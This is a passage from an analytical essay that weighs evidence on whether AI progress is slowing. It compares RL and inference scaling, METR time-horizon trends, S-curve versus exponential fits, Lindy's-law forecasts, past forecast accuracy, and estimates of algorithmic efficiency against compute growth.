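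This last estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because one of the two studies behind it used board games. The estimate that RL's slope is half as steep as inference's has better support, but all the training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the curves contain few data points and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best RL recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If a similar improvement applied to frontier models, a tenfold increase in RL would be worth as much as a tenfold increase in inference, and Ord's asymmetry would disappear. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so nobody outside the companies knows whether frontier models would improve as much.

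Ord also explains why RL should be inefficient. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, each token of text gives a model up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training, and a few bits later on. A pass or fail mark gives at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it. But a commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, Ord's discussion forum post of the argument, pointed out that a constant inefficiency would make RL need more compute at every level without making its slope shallower. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency grew during training.

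Another commenter thought Ord had undervalued what RL makes possible. The commenter argued that every model's accuracy eventually levels off as it works longer, and that RL raises that level. Even with a hundred times more inference compute, the purely pre-trained version of Grok 4 would probably not match the finished model's results. Ord agreed that RL lets models benefit from working longer, but replied that users still have to pay for the extra work every time.

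### Do RL training curves level off?

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL directly, in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-curve as compute, C, was multiplied:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. For their best recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters, they estimated A at 0.61, give or take 0.02, and B at about 2. With that steepness, the model goes from 10 per cent of its gain to 90 per cent as compute grows ninefold, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and its extrapolation closely matched the second half.

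The ceiling depended on the training recipe and the model, both of which could change. It wasn't a limit of the test, since it was well below a perfect score. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute.

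That last result links RL to pre-training, because if RL mostly makes a model better at choosing among strategies it learned earlier, gains from RL will depend on continued improvements in pre-training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics. It sorted the model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy and found that RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but others may have been too rare to turn up in 16 attempts.

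Many more attempts give a better idea of what a model can do at all. If it solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will almost always fail in one attempt but has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, RL raised the first share from 4 to 10 per cent and the second from 34 to 51 per cent. RL therefore did more than concentrate on what the model could already do fairly easily, though the gains on the planning task might still come from making very rare successes more common.

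Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the gains flatten. They compared an S-curve, which eventually levels off, with a line that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, and both fitted the first part of training almost equally well. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the results of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while those of the model trained on both mathematics and programming began to level off. Similar training runs can therefore give opposite impressions of whether the gains from RL are running out, and neither study includes a run at frontier scale.

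### Who pays for the longer answers

Training is a one-off cost that a company can spread over all its users, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore thinks that customers' budgets will limit a trend that depends on longer answers. Many consumers spend about a dollar a day on AI, and few could afford a thousand dollars a day.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated the hourly cost of several agents from a METR chart that plots their time horizons against spending. He divided the cost of each task by the time a person would take to do it, and compared the result with a human rate of about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near their limits, they cost far more: $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks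 of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this interpretation in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He points out that bigger jobs cost more whoever does them. Suppose a person earns $100 an hour, and an agent can do a one-hour task for $10. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $80, it uses eight times the money but still costs a tenth as much as the person. That improvement could be repeated many times before the agent became uneconomic. If the successor needed $400, its cost would have risen to half the person's, and a few more such steps would make it more expensive than the person. Only the second case is the worrying kind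 of inference scaling. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the numbers in his example are invented.

Ord's data can't settle the question either. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high. In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt added that METR's figures for small budgets come from cutting an agent off early, and that an agent set up for a small budget might do better. Comparing OpenAI's own models also gives evidence against rising costs. GPT-5, released four months after o3, handled longer tasks at about a third of the hourly cost.

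The price of a given ability has been falling. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that such costs fall five- to tenfold a year, although small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Costs do not always fall when expected. Ord (2025), a thread about o3's results on a set of visual puzzles, reports that the estimated cost of the cheaper version had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle.

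If prices keep falling at that rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. High inference costs would then delay the use of new abilities more than prevent it. They could still slow progress at the frontier if developers had to keep increasing the compute per task faster than compute got cheaper.

### The slowdown forecast of May 2025, checked

TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) made You's forecast sound firmer than it was, since You had written only that progress might slow once RL caught up with the rest of training. The ECI record for the period, with each half-year running from the middle of the month, is as follows:

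| Half-year | Record at start | Record at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to June 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| June to December 2025 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

Progress didn't slow within the year, contrary to part of Josh You's forecast. The part about compute was more accurate. Genewein and colleagues reported in 2026 that the later stages of training had begun to match and overtake pre-training in compute. By November, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to the growth rate Josh You had expected RL to settle at.

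The reasoning trend is 14 points a year, 8 points steeper than the old one. If all 8 of those points came from increasing RL compute tenfold every four months, then slowing to a tenfold increase every 20 months would reduce them to less than 2, and the total would fall to roughly 8 points a year. In the first half of 2026, the record rose at a rate of 15 points a year. Either the leading companies still had room to expand RL quickly, or better methods and the return of larger pre-training runs made up for slower growth in RL.

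The months after June are harder to judge. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, and by then Epoch AI's line had risen to 164.5, 2 points above the record. Two months without a new record is not unusual, since o1 held the record for more than three. The September data do not include scores for the two current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A new record in mid-November would have needed a score of about 168 to stay on Epoch AI's line, and any score from 164 to 174 would have fallen within the 90 per cent range.

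No result has clearly tested Ord's forecast yet. In November 2025 he said that 10 or 100 times more RL could bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability" beyond GPT-5 before cheap expansion ended. The record's 12-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 could be those jumps.

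## Can a fitted curve show whether progress is about to slow?

Josh You and Ord based their forecasts on the cost of compute. Many other forecasters fit a curve to past results and extend it. They usually use METR's time horizons, and have fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them.

### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR takes the logarithm of each record-setting model's time horizon, h, and draws a straight line through the results:

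log h = a + b · (release date)

The slope b determines the doubling time. In the paper that introduced the time horizon, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later estimates depend on the set of tasks and on where the fit begins:

| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
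|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | original | 196 (162–223) | ×3.6 |
| since 2023 | original | 165 (129–211) | ×4.6 |
| since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 (107–161) | ×7 |
| since 2024 | original | 109 | ×10 |
| since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 | ×17 |

The brackets show METR's intervals, which it doesn't give for the last two rows. In its November 2026 update, which used longer tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year.

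The choice of doubling time matters little over a few months but a great deal over a few years. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Two years of growth from there would give about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, with the 196-day doubling time. The 131-day doubling time would give about 570 hours, and the 89-day one would give about 3,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

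Errors in METR's human timings don't explain the growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those timings through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the true doubling time is shorter.

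Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. A model could therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

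The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, with 40 minutes in December 2024. Some of the speed-up that METR measured in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. But growth stayed fast afterwards. From o1 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every 100 days, or every 140 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its confidence interval, and both figures are well below 196 days.

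### Did the pace change in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In December 2025, it reported that growth in the best ECI score had sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. The 90 per cent figure is less exact than it looks, because it compares recent growth with growth between a few early models whose scores were very uncertain. In the data at the time, GPT-3.5's interval ran from 104 to 122 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133, so the earlier slope could have been much steeper or flatter.

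Fitting a curve to past results is also easier than predicting new ones with it, since a flexible enough curve can pass close to any set of points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results not yet included in the fit. Three of these were a single straight line, a line with at most one break, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a line that steepens gently to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

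For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later ones. It then added the next model and refitted the curve, repeating this until the data ran out. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error on results from the following six months. Epoch AI chose this period in advance because it was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the few years of data. It compared the curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

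The two separate lines did best on the first three measures combined. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in recent RL training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

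Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate. It repeated the comparison with individual observations or short stretches of data left out, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of the repeats. Several upward-bending curves qualified. Over six months they give nearly the same predictions as the two lines, but some imply years of steady progress on the ECI and others imply explosive progress.

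The contest has two further limits. Epoch AI put the pair of lines on its list because it knew that reasoning models had arrived, which nobody drawing a curve in June 2024 could have known. And none of the eight curves has a ceiling. A slowdown could have shown up only as a flatter second line, so the contest gives good evidence that progress sped up but wasn't designed to find an approaching plateau. There may also have been a later change of pace at one company, since METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

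### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued growth. The paper fits a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had dismissed the S-curve because its own fit put the midpoint far in the future. The paper's fit puts the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

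An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been roughly 200 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the choice to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. If a curve gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes, the error of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to the total of squared errors. A miss of only 10 per cent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss counts about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max miss. With errors measured in minutes, a curve could even give GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes, 60 times too long, and add only 4 to the total.

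In practice, the S-curve's midpoint depends on the five record-setting models of 2025, whose horizons rose from 56 minutes in February to 173 in November. Plotted in minutes, these horizons lie close to a straight line, as an S-curve does around its midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, they show a doubling every 165 days, faster than the long-run trend. The last model's horizon also had an uncertainty interval of 81 to 411 minutes, so a different sample of tasks could have moved the midpoint a long way.

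### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also tried a model with a more interesting account of what happened. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The paper fits separate S-curves over time to base ability and reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In its account, larger training runs drove exponential growth until they became too expensive, and then reasoning took over as the driver. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper.

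A theorem in the paper describes the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. If three methods each follow one of these curves, all three grow exponentially at first, and their product grows at three times the rate of any one of them. The product's growth rate falls to two-thirds of its initial value when the first method levels off, to one-third when the second does, and to almost nothing after the last.

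The theorem shows that a fixed stock of methods runs out, but it gives no way to estimate how large the stock is. Growth also can't speed up in this simplified version, because every factor grows at its full rate from the start. Growth in the time horizon did speed up, and the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can reproduce this only because its reasoning term switches on with o1-preview in September 2024.

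They compare the curves by their mean squared error on the time horizon. The last column takes the square root, which gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

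The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only model fitted by minimising the error in the table. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, and the three base-and-reasoning models maximise the likelihood of the passes and failures on individual tasks. The product of two exponentials, in the bottom row, should be able to fit about as well as METR's single exponential, because it takes nearly the same form when γ₂ is close to zero. Its error is eight times larger than METR's, and most of that gap probably comes from the different fitting methods.

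All the errors were also measured on language models already used to fit the curves, whereas Epoch AI tested its curves on later results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. They add that their models have more parameters than METR's, that nobody has validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply, and that two components leave out much of what developers do. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they asked for later data to decide between the curves.

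### What the later models showed

One measurement above the S-curve's ceiling already existed when the paper appeared. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025. The model had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the paper doesn't include this result. It was weak evidence by itself because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the curve. Its horizon was about 12 hours after METR's correction in March 2026, and the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. If the ceiling rose by as much, it would be about 310 minutes, still just below that interval. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 16 hours or more, at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 4 hours,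 according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The estimates for these models are very uncertain, but the uncertainty is mostly about how far above the ceiling they are.

The base-and-reasoning model needs a separate test because it follows METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. Extending the trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a 196-day doubling time gives a time horizon of about six hours for that month. Reasoning is then at its midpoint, so its further growth can at most double the horizon. Base ability is already past its midpoint, so it can add less than another doubling. The model's time horizon therefore can't exceed about 24 hours.

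By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information's account of METR's update, which Faisal cites. If a working week is 40 hours, this fitted model also failed, though less clearly than the single S-curve. Its limit is based on the old tasks, while GPT-6 Astra's result comes from new ones.

Neither failure refutes the claim that growth depends on new methods. A straight line through past results shows only that new methods have arrived in time so far. Marcus makes a similar point about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He notes that it doesn't show how developers achieved the gains, and he suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning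 is coming, a question they leave to people who know the field.

### Why the data can't reveal a distant ceiling

METR says it doesn't fit S-curves because small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. The logistic formula shows why. If growth started at rate r and has now slowed to rate g, a quantity that stands at y has a ceiling of

K = y / (1 − g/r)

The term in brackets is the fraction by which growth has slowed, and all the information about the ceiling comes from it. Suppose we can measure that fraction to within 10 percentage points:

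| Measured slowdown | Estimated ceiling | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times today's level | 5 times to unlimited |
| 20% | 5 times | 3.3 to 10 times |
| 50% (the midpoint) | 2 times | 1.7 to 2.5 times |

Measurement error makes the first estimate of the ceiling useless, but the same error hardly affects the last estimate. By the time the ceiling is easy to estimate, growth has already slowed by half.

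Real measurements are less precise than this example. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which leaves the growth rate uncertain by about 20 per cent in each direction. Growth could slow by 20 per cent without the data showing it, and by the formula that would mean a ceiling five times today's level, or 60 hours for Opus 4.6. Data up to February 2026 therefore couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 60 hours from one of 6,000, although a horizon that kept doubling every 131 days would reach 60 hours in about ten months.

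The formula also assumes that one S-curve describes the whole record. After a speed-up like the one in 2024, g is larger than r, so the formula gives a meaningless negative ceiling. The new method may still have a limit, but anyone estimating it has only the few models released since the change to work with.

### A forecast from age alone

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in his list of premature forecasts of slowdowns. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes should use Lindy's law and assume that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

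The law follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within seven is 7/14, so the median forecast is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the distribution's mean is infinite. The distribution gives a one-in-ten chance that the trend lasts more than another 63 years, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of more than another 693.

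The estimate from Lindy's law depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2017, the date Alexander gives for the first GPT model, lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 2/11, or 18 per cent. Counting from the speed-up of 2024 raises it to 2/4, or 50 per cent. Lindy's law doesn't determine which date to use, because that depends on the question. The 2024 date is right for someone asking about the recent pace, while the earlier dates are right for someone asking whether AI will keep improving at something like its long-run rate.

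We also have information that the law leaves out. Forecasters can estimate how many chips factories will make and how much companies can afford to spend, and such limits could end a trend however long it has lasted. Alexander recommends the law only as a default for people who have no model of these limits, and says others should have a reason to depart from it. This seems fair, and it means that someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of a plateau within two years needs evidence, as does someone who gives 2 per cent.

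### How earlier forecasts have done

Several forecasts of the time horizon are specific enough to check. The simplest extends METR's original trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's thread read its chart as giving an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and gave a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 as an example of such progress.

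In early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revised a January forecast for the end of the year after seven weeks.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 12 hours | January 2027 | February 2026 |
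| *AI 2027* | 4 hours at 80% success | end of 2025 | April 2026 |
| Fast scenario in Greenblatt | 8 hours | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | more than about 200 minutes | never | November 2025 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | end of 2026 | by November 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | end of 2026 | not by November 2026 |
| *metr time horizons now 10x year* | slower growth | 2026 or 2027 | not by November 2026 |

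Forecasts of progress have been both too slow and too fast. The plain exponential was almost a year too slow, which is a reason not to treat it as the neutral choice. The two faster forecasts were about four and six months too early. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, the commenter on tdo's thread couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that by the end of the year. None did, but Mythos Preview exceeded that level the following April.

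Cotra's forecasts show how much a single new result can change an extrapolation. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Then METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model could solve 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too low and guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

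The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is near the top of Cotra's January range and less than half the March guess. METR's David Rein wrote, in a post that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At METR's latest rate of growth, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months. A stronger model may still pass 100 hours before the year ends, but so far the March revision looks like an overreaction to a very uncertain measurement.

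Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful much beyond a week. Several people can divide a month-long software project into parts, but they can't usefully share fixing one small bug. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching improvement in the model. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, a curve fitted to tasks that take a few hours may not hold for tasks that take several hundred.

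Naam finds that the forecasts are much less accurate for work inside AI companies. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, and the *AI 2027* team had warned that real work would lag behind METR's tasks. But Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the fitted curves imply. If that continues, even a correct forecast of METR's time horizon will overstate how quickly AI is improving at real research.

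## What drives the gains, and how long can the drivers keep growing?

Curves fitted to past results leave out what companies put in to get them. The third test looks at those inputs, and tries to separate gains from better methods from gains bought with more computing. Researchers usually multiply the two together:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency doubles when a new recipe reaches the same performance with half the training compute.

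Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. If efficiency also triples every year, which is a common estimate, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the added chips contribute 0.60 and efficiency 0.48, so the chips account for 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

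Both numbers are uncertain. A company's total computing power can grow without its training runs growing, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The efficiency figure is far less certain than the compute figure.

### Measuring efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of estimating efficiency. One is to pick a level of performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls from model to model. Few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score, so this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

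The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this for hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

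Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues got about sixfold a year from their main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold from two others. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One direct comparison suggests a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU knowledge test.

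Several well-known estimates cluster around three- or fourfold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured by that agreement. Some of the estimates measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one, and these costs can fall for different reasons.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

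In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such gains by removing later improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind all the GPT models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was only 7.9.

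They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large run in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change since 2012 | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
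| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold growth a year. Counted in factors of ten, 88 per cent of it comes from the first two changes, both of which help more at larger scale. The gain from such a change has roughly the form

gain = k · Cˢ

where C is training compute and s is above zero if the new method makes better use of extra compute than the old one did. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the measured advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM would grow by 63 per cent a year just because developers keep training larger models. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that implies an s of about 0.35. Nobody has to invent anything for this "algorithmic progress" to continue. Measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models would show no progress at all.

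In that case the two factors in effective compute are not separate, and a slowdown in one also slows the other. The table starts from today's rough rates of fourfold growth in compute and threefold in efficiency, and compares two extremes:

| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute if efficiency is independent | Effective compute if efficiency depends wholly on scale |
|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×12 | ×12 |
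| ×2 | ×6 | ×3.5 |
| none | ×3 | none |

There are good reasons to doubt the second extreme. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in historical data and judged it negligible, although later models also tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of compute and release date hard to separate. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't explain.

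*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because developers were planning large training runs and looked for methods to suit them. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

### How much comes from better data

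The other explanation for the large gains is that developers changed the training text more than the network. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, write some of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Training a small model on a larger one's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

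For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it only 3.7-fold.

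With both changes, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, so estimates that add up the published benefits of many small improvements are probably too high.

Patel and Han's largest runs used a few hundred times less compute than GPT-2, and they doubt that the split holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it gains more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can absorb almost everything. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory, a benefit that efficiency figures measured on small models don't include.

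The estimates lead to very different accounts of what has driven progress, even if compute grew fourfold a year in every case:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute | Share from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | ×1.57 | ×6 | 75% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | ×2.1 | ×8 | 65% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | ×3 | ×12 | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues | ×6 | ×24 | 44% |
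| Epoch AI's best guess | ×10 | ×40 | 38% |

The first three rows cover pre-training only, and the two lowest figures come from small experiments, so the higher figures are more relevant to recent models. Even in the last row, more than a third of the growth comes from an input companies have to pay for.

### What a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a forecast. In their model, a longer time horizon requires more effective compute, and efficiency improves when companies spend compute on experiments. If the compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, g, then in the long run

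growth of the time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

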